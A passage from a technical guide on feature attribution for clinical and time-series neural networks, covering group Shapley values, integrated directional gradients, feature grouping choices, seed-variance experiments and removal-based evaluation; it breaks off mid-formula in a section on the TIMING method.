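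Group Shapley values switch all the features in a group from baseline to actual at once. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output when the groups in $S$ have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. With two groups, the value for group A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\big] .$$

With two groups, the group Shapley value averages the effect of switching group A from its baseline to its actual values first and the effect of switching it last. With more groups, it averages over all orders. Each group is always entirely at its baseline or entirely at its actual values, so an invertible recoding within a group, such as a ratio or a logarithm, can't change the result. Chen and colleagues recommend group Shapley values for this reason. The Owen value extends the method by dividing each group's value among its features.

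Group Shapley values require $2^G$ model outputs for $G$ groups, which is 32 for five groups and more than a million for twenty. They also combine feature values from different records. Giving a patient the vital signs of someone in shock and the laboratory results of an average person may produce an input unlike anything in the training data.

The group Shapley value of one group can also depend on how the analyst groups the *other* features. In a constructed example with $F = x_1 x_2 x_3$, a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones, the group Shapley value of $x_3$ is 1/2 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ form a group and 1/3 if all three features are separate. Integrated gradients gives each feature 1/3 under either grouping, so the pair's total is 2/3. The pair gets more than $x_3$ because it contains two of the interacting features, whereas group Shapley values split the output equally between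 the pair and $x_3$.

Integrated directional gradients are another option. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, developed them for text, with groups taken from the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each group, the method integrates the slope of the output in the direction of that group's distance from the baseline. Written out, this is the signed total of integrated gradients divided by the length of that distance:

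$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \mathrm{IG}_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} (x_i - x'_i)^2}} .$$

The method then takes absolute values and scales them to add up to 1 over all listed groups. The results are called dividends. A group's value is its own dividend plus those of all listed groups inside it. In "Frenetic but not really funny", which the classifier labelled negative, "Frenetic but" has a value of 0.407 and "not really funny" has 0.454.

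Dividing by the distance makes the result depend on units. In the earlier risk score example, with heart rate, lactate and the pair as the listed groups, heart rate's value is 0.03 and lactate's is 0.86 in clinical units. With z-scores, they are 0.26 and 0.33, although the model and the baseline are the same. This matters more for clinical measurements than for word embeddings, whose dimensions have no separate units.

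Sikdar and colleagues interpret a group's dividend as the importance of the interaction between its features. But with z-scores, the pair's dividend is 0.41 even though the risk score is linear and has no interactions. The values also can't be negative, so they don't show whether a group raises or lowers the risk, though Sikdar and colleagues note that the sign of the integral can show this. For clinical groups, the signed total before the division is easier to interpret.

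Groups can include people as well as features. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin, 2021) proposes GroupIG to explain why a model's predictions differ between two samples, such as last month's patients and this month's. GroupIG moves every record in one sample along a straight path to a partner in the other and attributes the difference to any block of features and people, such as the laboratory results of patients over 65. If the difference is between average predictions, GroupIG amounts to a signed average of ordinary integrated gradients over the pairs. In a nonlinear model, the choice of pairs can change the split between features, so the calculation is worth repeating with different pairs.

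### Choosing the groups

Clinical features can usually be grouped in more than one natural way. Suppose creatinine, a marker of kidney function, adds 0.9 to the risk score, heart rate adds 0.6 and lactate adds 1.25. If the features are grouped by type of measurement, the laboratory tests (creatinine and lactate) account for 78% of the total. If they are grouped by organ system, with lactate under circulation, circulation accounts for 67% and the kidneys for the rest. Both summaries are correct, but the first emphasises laboratory tests and the second emphasises circulation.

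Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to which grouping is better. Sergeev, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Discovery of Feature Groups in Clinical Time Series*, built intensive-care models that process each group of features separately before combining them. They compared groups by measurement type, groups by organ system and groups that the model learned by clustering the weights of its features. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better:

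| Grouping | Circulatory failure, HiRID | Death, HiRID | Decompensation, MIMIC-III | Death, MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.605 | 0.387 | 0.512 |
| Measurement type | 0.402 | 0.627 | 0.380 | 0.521 |
| Organ system | 0.406 | 0.623 | 0.374 | 0.526 |
| Learned (K-means) | 0.393 | 0.631 | 0.381 | 0.525 |

Grouping features by type and by organ system gave almost the same scores, with differences of at most 0.006. The learned groups for death in HiRID scored about as well but were quite different from the expert groups. For decompensation, the model put every feature into a single group.

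Learned groups can also change from one training run to the next. On synthetic data with known groups, the method's agreement with those groups averaged 0.23 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It found the right groups only from some starting points. If an analyst relearns the groups along with the model, a change in group totals may come from the attributions, the groups or both. Keeping the groups fixed when comparing models avoids this ambiguity.

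Kotula and colleagues faced the same choice with their 31,418 medical concepts. Grouping the concepts by diagnosis category gave 1,232 groups, and clustering them by meaning gave 1,077. Their models with individual concepts, diagnosis categories and clusters had AUROCs between 0.859 and 0.870. One diagnosis category contained all the concepts without a diagnosis code, and the summed attribution for such a mixed group would have no clear meaning.

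Some features belong in more than one group. Sergeev and colleagues give the example of body fluid levels, which concern both the circulation and the kidneys, and also tested overlapping groups. Counting an attribution in full for both groups would break completeness. Splitting it between the groups with fixed weights that add up to 1 preserves completeness, but the weights are another choice to report.

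### When to trust a group ranking

A group ranking is more trustworthy than a feature ranking when features that can replace each other are in the same group and the totals keep their signs. In the two-sensor example, adding a dominant second task moved nearly all the attribution from one sensor to the other. If both sensors are in one group, its total falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. If they are in different groups, one group loses almost all its attribution and the other's nearly doubles, so grouping does not help.

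The stability of a group's total attribution depends on whether errors in the individual attributions offset each other. Suppose retraining changes two attributions with a standard deviation of 0.3 each. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.42 if the changes are independent, 0.13 if their correlation is −0.9, and 0.58 if it is +0.9. If the attributions in a group all rise and fall together between training runs, their total may therefore be less stable than any one of them.

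A group total is also less reliable when large positive and negative attributions mostly cancel. In group A above, a 10% error in the +2 entry changes the total of 1 by 20%, while the same relative error in one of B's entries changes its total by about 3%. When the absolute and signed totals are far apart because of this cancellation, the individual features are usually more informative than the group.

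Analysts shouldn't use absolute totals to rank groups with very different numbers of entries unless they allow for noise. Whichever rule they use to combine attributions, they should fix the groups before seeing the attributions and then try one other sensible grouping. If moving lactate from laboratory tests to circulation changes which group comes first, the ranking depends mainly on where lactate is placed, and lactate's own attribution is more useful than the ranking.

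## Measuring how far a modelling choice moves the result

Scaling, missing-value encoding and extra tasks can all change attributions, but the size of the change depends on the data and the network, so analysts have to measure it themselves. The main difficulty is that retraining a network with a different random seed also changes its attributions.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained two LSTMs with different seeds to predict how long a jet engine will keep running. They ranked all the sensor readings in each record by the absolute size of their integrated-gradients attributions. Across 40 test engines, the rank correlation between the two networks was 0.63. When they added slight noise to one network's inputs, a common robustness test, the correlation between its rankings before and after was 0.98, so that test would have missed the disagreement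 between seeds. Two seeds can't show how typical 0.63 is. The networks might also have agreed better on each sensor's total attribution, because credit can move between neighbouring time steps without changing the total.

### A crossed experiment with 180 models

A crossed experiment trains models with every combination of the choices. Three scalings, three missing-value encodings and two task set-ups make 18 settings, and ten seeds for each make 180 models. For a network that predicts death in hospital, the options could be:

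| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Z-score; min-max; logarithm, then z-score (for features that are always positive) |
| Missing values | Training mean; training mean with an indicator; last value carried forward with an indicator |
| Tasks | Death; death and length of stay |

The experiment then has six steps:

1. Fix everything else before training: the split of patients, the test records to explain, the target output (here the logit of death), the feature groups and the rule for adding up attributions. Give every setting the same architecture and the same amount of tuning.

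2. Write one baseline in original units and convert it for each model. A heart rate of 70 and a lactate of 1 at every hour, all observed, becomes −0.5 and −0.5 after the z-scoring used earlier, and 0.21 and 0.05 after min-max scaling. This healthy record works better here than the training mean, which is also a placeholder and would give many missing entries an attribution of zero.

3. Train ten models for each setting. Each seed should change the initial weights as well as the order of the training data.

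4. Drop inaccurate models by a rule chosen in advance. For example, keep a model if its AUROC for death on the validation patients is within 0.01 of a stated reference value. Report how many models each setting loses.

5. Compute the attributions for the same test records and check the completeness gap for every model. Add each indicator's attribution to that of its feature. For the models trained on logarithms, compute the attributions along a straight path in logarithms and again along a straight path in original units. Both calculations use the same trained network, so any difference between them comes from the path.

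6. Calculate the measures below, first for models that differ only in their seed and then for models from different settings.

The tolerance in step 4 can cover more than one measure of performance. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers on equally good models, treats two models as equivalent if they are within a tolerance on every chosen measure. It makes sense to include a measure of calibration, such as log loss, because doubling every logit leaves AUROC unchanged but doubles all the attributions.

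If a setting loses most of its models, the few that remain are probably unusual, and comparing them with other settings could be misleading.

### Three measures on one pair of models

In a constructed example, two models explain the same patient. Their attributions, with ranks in brackets, are:

| Feature | Group | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | Laboratory | 1.25 (1) | 1.10 (1) |
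| Heart rate | Vital signs | 0.60 (2) | 0.30 (5) |
| Creatinine | Laboratory | 0.50 (3) | 0.65 (2) |
| Blood pressure | Vital signs | 0.40 (4) | 0.55 (3) |
| Age | Background | 0.25 (5) | 0.40 (4) |

The laboratory tests have a **group share** of 58% in both models (1.75 out of 3.00). All the attributions here are positive, but in real data some can be negative. One workable rule for real data is to add up each group's signed attributions for each patient, take the absolute value, average over patients and divide by the sum of these averages over all groups.

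**Rank correlation.** Spearman's formula uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature, where $n$ is the number of features:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1)}{5 \times 24} = 0.4 .$$

Heart rate's fall from second to fifth place accounts for most of the drop. With signed attributions, the ranks should use absolute values.

**Overlap of the top $k$.** The two lists share two of their three highest-ranked features, so the top-3 overlap is 2/3. Some papers instead use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. Here the index is 2/4.

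Overlap needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two unrelated rankings of $n$ features share a fraction $k/n$ of their top $k$ on average, which is 3/5 here, so the overlap of 2/3 is barely better than chance. With 100 features and the same $k$, an overlap of 2/3 would be strong agreement.

The three measures lead to different conclusions about the same two models. Reporting attributions only by group would show no change in the laboratory tests, but a list of the two main reasons for a prediction, given to a doctor, would include heart rate for one model and creatinine for the other.

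Rank correlation and overlap are best calculated for each patient and then averaged, because averaging the attributions first can hide changes. Suppose one setting gives laboratory tests 40% of the attribution for half the patients and 80% for the rest, and another setting swaps the two groups' percentages. The average is 60% under both settings, although every patient's explanation has changed.

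### Dividing the variance

With many models, an analysis of variance divides the variation in a measure between the choices, their interactions and the seeds. For the share of laboratory tests $y$, with scaling $a$, encoding $b$, task set-up $c$ and seed $r$, the model is

$$y_{abcr} = \mu + S_a + E_b + T_c + (SE)_{ab} + (ST)_{ac} + (ET)_{bc} + (SET)_{abc} + \varepsilon_{abcr} .$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, the single letters are the average effects of each choice, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between seeds. The terms in brackets are interactions, which are the parts of a combined change that the separate effects don't predict.

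A smaller constructed example has two scalings, two encodings and two seeds. The entries are the laboratory share in percent for each of the eight models:

| Scaling | Training mean | Carried forward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-score | 58, 62 | 48, 52 | 55 |
| Min-max | 56, 60 | 38, 42 | 49 |
| Average | 59 | 45 | 52 |

Each encoding's average is 7 points from the overall average of 52, so over the eight models encoding contributes a sum of squares of $8 \times 7^2 = 392$. Each scaling's average is 3 points from the overall average, so scaling contributes $8 \times 3^2 = 72$. If the two effects were additive, z-scoring with the training mean would average $52 + 3 + 7 = 62$, but it averages 60. The averages for all four settings differ from the additive prediction by 2 points, so the interaction contributes $8 \times 2^2 = 32$. Each model is also 2 points from the average for its setting,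 so the seeds contribute 32 as well.

| Source | Sum of squares | Share | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 392 | 74% | 73% |
| Scaling | 72 | 14% | 12% |
| Interaction | 32 | 6% | 5% |
| Seeds | 32 | 6% | 11% |

The correction is needed because seed variation also makes the averages for different settings differ by chance. Eight models with four setting averages leave four independent comparisons between seeds, so the seed variance is $32/4 = 8$. Seed variation therefore adds 8 on average to each of the other three rows. The last column subtracts 8 from each of those rows and adds the total to the seed row.

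In a larger design with few seeds, chance differences between settings can look like a substantial effect. With 18 settings and three seeds each, differences between settings would account for 17/53, or 32%, of the variation from noise alone. With ten seeds each, they would account for 17/179, or 9%. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) shows this bias using random numbers in a design with four model variants and three seeds. The variants' share of the variance stays above zero even though they don't differ.

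Dropping inaccurate models leaves some settings with fewer seeds than others, so the simple sums above no longer add up exactly. One solution is to fit the same terms by regression. Another is to keep an equal number of randomly chosen models from each setting.

Variance shares depend on the options included in the experiment and the measure used, so they don't transfer easily to other experiments. For example, adding an absurd placeholder would raise the share for encoding. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) divides up the variance in scores for automated explanations of language models' internal features. For one model, paraphrasing accounted for 4% of the variance in one score and 29% (95% interval 15% to 46%) in another. An analyst can get similar intervals by resampling the seeds within each setting and repeating the calculation.

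The same approach can show whether a choice affects some patients more than others. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement-learning agents, separates overall differences between seeds from cases where a seed does unusually well on particular test maps. Using patient records in place of maps would separate a shift that affects all patients from one that affects only some.

### Telling an encoding effect from seed variation

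Suppose two hospitals each compare two encodings, using five seeds per encoding. These constructed figures are again the laboratory share in percent:

| Seed | Hospital A, training mean | Hospital A, carried forward | Hospital B, training mean | Hospital B, carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 52 | 60 | 52 |
| 2 | 58 | 54 | 45 | 63 |
| 3 | 61 | 50 | 66 | 47 |
| 4 | 59 | 53 | 51 | 66 |
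| 5 | 62 | 51 | 58 | 57 |
| Average | 60 | 52 | 56 | 57 |
| Standard deviation | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.2 | 7.8 |

With only the first seed, carrying values forward would appear to lower the laboratory share by 8 points in both hospitals. That is right for hospital A, where the difference between the averages is 8 points, with a standard error of 1. In hospital B, the average share is 1 point higher when values are carried forward, with a standard error of 5, so there is no sign of an encoding effect.

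Training one model per setting isn't enough to distinguish these cases because it doesn't show how much the attributions vary with the seed. Explaining predictions for more patients doesn't fix this. Ten thousand test patients would give a precise average for the model trained with seed 1, but another seed would still produce a different model.

A permutation test does not assume that the shares are normally distributed. In hospital A, every model with the training mean has a higher share than every model with values carried forward. If the encoding made no difference, all 252 ways of dividing the ten models into two sets of five would be equally likely. Only two of them separate the sets completely, so the probability of complete separation by chance is 0.8%.

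Rank correlation and overlap compare two models at a time, so the analyst can compare pairs of models from the same setting with pairs from different settings. If the average rank correlation is 0.63 within each setting and 0.60 between settings, changing the encoding adds little to the effect of retraining. If it is 0.95 within and 0.60 between, the encoding has a large effect. Each model appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent, and a permutation test should shuffle the setting labels among the models, not among the pairs.

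Integrated gradients is linear in the model, so analysts can average signed attributions over seeds. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) applies this property to ensembles. A group share is a ratio, so the average share across seeds can differ from the averaged model's share.

### A cheaper design for large models

If 180 models are too many to train, the analyst can choose a reference setting and change one choice at a time. This gives six settings: the reference, two other scalings, two other encodings and one other task set-up. With three to five seeds per setting, the analyst trains 18 to 30 models.

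This design misses all pairwise and three-way interactions among scaling, encoding and tasks. In the eight-model example, the reference combination of z-scoring with the training mean gives a laboratory share of 60%. Switching to min-max scaling lowers the share by 2 points, and switching to carried-forward values lowers it by 10. Adding these changes gives a predicted share of 48% when both switches are made, but the actual share is 40%. The interaction between scaling and encoding accounted for only 6% of the sum of squares, but leaving it out makes this prediction 8 points too high.

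The interaction between encoding and tasks is especially important to check in hospital data, because adding a length-of-stay task can lead the network to use missingness indicators, which a single-task experiment wouldn't reveal. One check that needs little extra computation is to add a seventh setting that changes all three choices at once. If the resulting change differs from the sum of the separate changes by more than seed variation, the choices interact. This check can't identify which choices interact, and it can miss interactions that cancel out.

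The design with fewer models is also less precise. Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 8 points, as in hospital B. With five seeds per setting, the difference between two scalings has a standard error of 5.1 points. In the crossed experiment, all 180 models help estimate the effect of each of the three choices. Each scaling has 60 models, so the average difference between two scalings has a standard error of 1.5 points.

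Five seeds per setting are much better than three, because with three the two sets of results separate completely by luck 10% of the time. Ranking two features of similar importance may take many more seeds. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) suggest averaging attributions over at least $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the average difference between the two features' attributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If lactate's attribution exceeds heart rate's by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the minimum is 25 models. If the differences are normally distributed, averaging over 25 models would still rank the two features in the wrong order about 5% of the time.

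Caraker and colleagues also recommend a test for unstable rankings that needs only five models and uses a cut-off of 1.96 standard errors. With five models, the usual cut-off from the t distribution is 2.78.

### Training randomness and equally accurate models

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of this kind that includes integrated gradients, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. (The "Rashomon effect" means the existence of many equally good models.) They trained sets of 100 networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), or in all three. They used three tabular datasets (spoken letters, handwritten digits and synthetic waveforms) and two image datasets (Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10).

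They kept networks whose accuracy was within a given tolerance of the best in the set, using ten tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. When two networks predicted the same class for an input, they measured the overlap between the networks' top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. They did this for integrated gradients, plain gradients, occlusion (which hides parts of the input) and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network layer by layer).

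On the tabular data, changing the initial weights generally lowered overlap more than changing the data order or dropout, and the pattern was similar for all four attribution methods. An experiment that changes only the data order would therefore probably underestimate seed variation. The problem would also be hard to notice from accuracy, since at the smallest batch size, spoken-letter networks with different initial weights averaged 86.2% correct with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

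The sources of randomness differed less on images than on tabular data, possibly because the two sets of experiments used different architectures. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance agreement is more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. But two unrelated rankings share 10% of their top 10% on average, regardless of the number of features.

Their results suggest some caution about using ten seeds. Their estimate of the fraction of networks that met the tolerance had a typical standard deviation of 0.097 with ten networks and 0.032 with 100. These figures concern accuracy, so they don't show how many seeds are needed to estimate a group share.

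Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, varied the model seed and the explainer seed separately, using SHAP rather than integrated gradients. SHAP fills in absent features from a random sample of background records, so its attributions can change even when the model stays the same. Their main experiments covered four tabular datasets and five kinds of model, with five seeds for each source of randomness and 100 background records.

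Changing the model generally caused more disagreement than changing the background sample on the two small datasets, German Credit (988 records) and Diabetes (392), but changing the background sample caused more on the two large ones, ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit (about 45,000 each). The experiments did not vary the model and background seeds together, so the results can't show how the two interact.

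These are the results for a transformer when only the explainer seed changed:

| Dataset | Pairs of runs with a different top three |
|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% |
| Diabetes | 30% |
| ACS Income | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs. Using 1,600 background records instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs whose top three features differed from 49% to 19%.

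Hwang and colleagues contrast these rates with the distance between the attribution vectors, which exceeded its threshold in about 0% of pairs. They call this an illusion of stability. But the distance threshold is harder to exceed. Any change in the top three exceeds the other threshold, while the distance must be comparable to that produced by randomly redistributing the attributions. For Give Me Some Credit, the distance threshold under their formula is about 0.12 on the probability scale, which is large for a dataset where only 6.7% of borrowers fall into serious arrears.

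Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline has no explainer seed, so rerunning it on the same model gives the same attributions. The disagreement that Hwang and colleagues found on large datasets may therefore be mostly irrelevant to it. Expected gradients draws random baselines, so anyone using it should vary the explainer seed too.

### Experiments that change the preprocessing

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared the effect of a preprocessing choice with an explainer's own noise. He trained a random forest to predict income, kept it fixed, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of 3, 5 or 10 bins. He defined the bins in two ways, giving six conditions, and explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people in each. AUROC was 0.914 with the original ages and at least 0.910 in every binned condition.

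For KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, the typical change in age's attribution was 2.4 to 59 times as large as the change from rerunning the explainer. For LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, the typical change exceeded the change from rerunning in only two of the six conditions. The rankings hardly changed in any condition, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979 and a median top-three overlap of 100%. An analyst who measured only rankings would have missed the change in age's attribution.

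Rerunning integrated gradients with a fixed baseline gives the same result each time, so any change would exceed rerun noise. For a choice made before training, the relevant comparison is retraining noise. Patel also trained a second forest on binned ages and found that the change was about twice as large as with the fixed forest and the same number of bins. But this comparison uses only one forest for each representation, so some of the difference may come from retraining alone.

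No one seems to have published an experiment that varies scaling, missing-value encoding and task set-up together for integrated gradients. Searches of preprints found none, although a medical journal might contain one. Related work usually holds some of these choices fixed. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds that subtle preprocessing choices can significantly alter explanations, but it studies SHAP rather than integrated gradients. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) trains models repeatedly and explains them with SHAP and LIME, but keeps the data split and preprocessing the same. Ganesh and colleagues observe that much of the formal work on equally good models also assumes a fixed, preprocessed dataset. That assumption leaves out the choices that the 180-model experiment would test.

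## Checking attributions against the model's behaviour

Attributions that hardly change between seeds, scalings and encodings can still mislead. Take the earlier risk score $F = (\text{temperature} - 37)^2$, with a baseline temperature of 36 and a patient at 38. The score is 1 at both temperatures, so temperature gets an attribution of 0, and accurate networks would all give the same result. But raising the temperature to 39 would raise the score to 4. The zero is correct as a share of the output difference, but it doesn't mean that the model's output is independent of temperature. To find out how a model uses a feature, the analyst has to change the inputs or the training data and observe the effect.

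### Removing the highest-ranked entries

In a removal test, the analyst replaces the entries with the largest attributions and records how much the output changes. If the ranking is good, replacing the top 50 entries should change the output more than replacing 50 random ones. The test measures what this model uses for this record. It takes little compute because each removal needs one pass through the network and no retraining.

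When checking attributions by removing features, it is better to measure the change in the model's output than the change in its accuracy. Jang and colleagues point out that accuracy depends on the true labels as well as the model. If a model relies on a misleading feature, removing that feature can improve accuracy even though its high attribution was correct.

Removing one reading at a time can miss an effect when readings are correlated. Suppose a score depends on the day's highest heart rate, and the patient's heart rate peaks at 110 in two successive hours. Removing either reading does not change the score, because the other remains, but removing both lowers it. Removing one reading at a time also creates records unlike any in the training data, such as a heart rate that drops to 80 for a single hour. Removing neighbouring hours together reduces both problems.

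### The replacement value

An analyst "removes" an entry by writing another value in its cell, which causes the same problem as using a placeholder for a missing measurement. In the earlier lactate model with a placeholder of 0, replacing a lactate of 4 with the mean lowers the score by 1.25. If the analyst also switches the indicator to "missing", the score falls by 1.55, because the model also responds to the absence of a test.

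The replacement value can also favour attributions computed with the same value as the baseline. In the earlier risk score, a baseline of raw zeros ranks heart rate first, while the population mean ranks lactate first. Removing the top-ranked feature lowers the score by these amounts:

| Baseline for the attributions | Feature removed | Replaced with zero | Replaced with the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
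| Raw zeros | Heart rate | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Population mean | Lactate | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Each ranking performs best on the test that uses the same baseline as the ranking. This always happens when the score is linear, because an entry's attribution then equals the drop in the score from replacing that entry with its baseline value.

To test for this bias, the analyst can compute attributions with two baselines, such as zeros and means, and score both sets using each baseline as the replacement. The comparison should also include a third replacement that neither set used as its baseline, such as the previous reading. Zeros often change the output more than means do, so each score should be compared with the score of a random ranking under the same replacement. If the set that scores higher depends on the replacement, the test is partly measuring whether the baseline and replacement match. If one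 set scores higher under all three replacements, such a match can't explain its lead.

Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Time to Focus*, used zero as both the baseline and the removal value on six standardised time series datasets. They started from all zeros and restored points in order of importance until 90% of the predictions matched the originals. Even with the shared value, integrated gradients didn't consistently need the fewest points. On one industrial dataset it needed 70% of them, while feature ablation (which replaces features one at a time) needed 44%. On gesture recordings, integrated gradients needed 12% and feature ablation 26%. Feature ablation and feature permutation have identical figures throughout the table, which suggests that the two implementations did the same thing.

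*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) proposes that the effect of a replacement may also depend on the class. If a network classifies a flat line as "healthy", replacing readings with zeros can change its prediction for sick patients but not for healthy ones, however good the attributions are. Reporting removal scores separately for each class would reveal this difference.

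More realistic replacements help, but they change what the test measures. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-XAI*, compared three replacements on intensive-care records. They added up the changes in prediction as they removed entries, and used the error of a generative model to measure how unrealistic the altered records were:

| Replacement | Total change in prediction | Unrealism |
|---|---|---|
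| Zero | 28.12 | 0.840 |
| Average | 14.85 | 0.222 |
| Last value carried forward | 12.98 | 0.093 |

They conclude that zeros exaggerate the changes and recommend carrying the last value forward instead. However, the carried value can be almost the same as the one it replaces. If a patient's heart rate has been 140 all day, carrying the last value forward leaves the input unchanged.

Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GRAIL* that fixed replacements, such as a flat line or noise, often dominate an explanation. They use a generator to fill in whole regions, such as one wave of a heartbeat, with values that are plausible given the rest of the record. When features are correlated, a good generator restores much of what the analyst removed. For example, if two hourly readings are always equal and one is removed, the generator will recover it exactly from the other, and the model's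 output won't change even if the model relies only on the removed reading.

### Permuting a group and retraining without it

Permuting a group means giving each patient the group's values from another randomly chosen patient. All the values, including the missingness indicators, must come from the same donor to preserve relationships within the group. The resulting change in predictions shows how much the model uses the group across a set of patients. Shuffling each of five groups ten times takes 50 passes over the test set.

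Retraining without the group shows instead whether the remaining features can support equally good predictions. This takes much more computation. With five groups and ten seeds, the analyst trains 50 networks, plus ten that use all the features. If a second model used the group to fill in missing values in other features, the analyst must also remove those filled-in values.

The three linear models of two equal hourly heart rates, described earlier, show the difference. With a standard deviation of 20 beats per minute, shuffling changes the score by these average squared amounts:

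| Weights, earlier and later hour | Shuffle earlier hour | Shuffle later hour | Shuffle both together | Error added by retraining without earlier hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.02 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0 |
| −0.02 and 0.04 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0 |

Shuffling the hours separately shows how each model divides its weight between them, while shuffling them together gives the same result for all three models. Retraining without the earlier hour does not reduce performance in any row, because the later hour contains the same information. A model can therefore depend heavily on a group of inputs that isn't needed for equally good predictions.

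If interchangeable features are in different groups, permuting one group has the same problem as shuffling a single hour. Like group Shapley values, permuting a group also combines values from different patients into records that may be unrealistic.

*TimeSliver* (2026) keeps only the time points with the highest attributions, sets the rest to zero in both the training and test data, retrains four architectures, and averages their accuracy. This tests whether the chosen points contain enough information to predict the class, but not whether the original model used them.

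The pattern of removal can also reveal the class. Suppose the attributions are highest at hour 3 for one class and at hour 7 for the other. A retrained network could then predict the class from which hour is not zero, even if the readings were noise. The analyst can check for this by training a network on the pattern alone, with 1 for points kept and 0 for points removed, and testing whether it predicts the class better than chance.

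### Planting a known signal

To test the whole procedure, an analyst can plant a signal in synthetic sequences. For example, half the records get a six-hour rise in one feature, and the label depends only on whether the rise is present. After training a network on these records, the analyst measures how much of the attribution falls on those six hours. This shows whether the method can find a signal whose location is known. Each signal requires at least one new training run, and a good result may not hold for the real model.

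The network must use the planted signal. High accuracy doesn't prove that it does, since another feature might reveal the label. If the network does use the signal, removing the rise from some records should reverse their predictions. When the signal is independent of the other features, the correct attributions are known, but the signal is easier to find than most real ones. Adding a noisy copy to another feature is more realistic because it makes the features correlated. However, the network may then use either one, so the correct attributions are no longer known.

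Integrated gradients has had mixed results on planted signals. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measures how well several methods find the important points by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On two synthetic datasets, integrated gradients scored 0.752 and 0.576, higher than both WinIT (0.507 and 0.457) and Dynamask, which learns a mask over the input (0.220 and 0.442). On four synthetic datasets in *TimeSliver*, integrated gradients scored between 0.36 and 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.34 on the last. In the time series experiments of *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), no method closely matched the true distribution of importance.

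The answer key used to score attributions can also be doubtful. In Switch-Feature, a common synthetic dataset, a hidden state determines which of three features sets the probability of the label, and the key marks only that feature as relevant. But the network doesn't receive the state as input and has to infer it from all three features, so correct attributions should give some credit to features that the key marks as irrelevant. In State, another common dataset, the transition probabilities that Jang and colleagues report keep the system in one state about 90% of the time, so always choosing the same feature, without looking at the model, would match the key at about 90% of the time steps.

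### TIMING and the cancellation of opposite effects

Jang and colleagues argue that the usual removal tests undervalue integrated gradients, because removing many entries at once lets positive and negative effects cancel. In a constructed example, four entries add +2, −2, +0.5 and +0.4 to the output. If entries are ranked by the size of their effect, the first two are removed and the output doesn't change. A bad ranking that puts the last two first gets a better score, because removing them changes the output by 0.9.

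They demonstrate the problem using a network that predicts death in intensive care. After removing the top 10% of points, they measured the share of predictions that stayed the same (lower is better). When they ranked points by the absolute size of their integrated gradients, 97.4% stayed the same. When they ranked the same attributions by signed value, so that points supporting the prediction came first, only 85.5% did, the best result in the comparison, even though the attributions were no more accurate.

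Their solution is to remove entries one at a time and add up the absolute changes. Write $x^{(k)}$ for the input after removing the $k$ entries with the largest absolute attributions, and $F_j$ for the probability of class $j$. The cumulative prediction difference after $K$ removals is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j} \big| F_j(x^{(k)}) - F_j(x^{(k-1)}) \big| .$$

In the example, the good ranking now scores 4 and the bad one 0.9. A companion score, cumulative prediction preservation, removes the *lowest*-ranked entries first, so a smaller total is better.

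Jang and colleagues also propose a new attribution method, TIMING. Shrinking the whole series towards zero at once has a second drawback besides the unrealistic inputs described earlier: it never breaks the relationships between time steps. TIMING therefore keeps some stretches of the series at their actual values while the rest shrinks. Let $M$ be a table with 1 for entries that shrink and 0 for entries that stay. For one such table, the attribution is

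$$x_{t,d}\, M_{t,d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c\big(\alpha (M \odot x) + (1 - M) \odot x\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}} \, d\alpha ,$$

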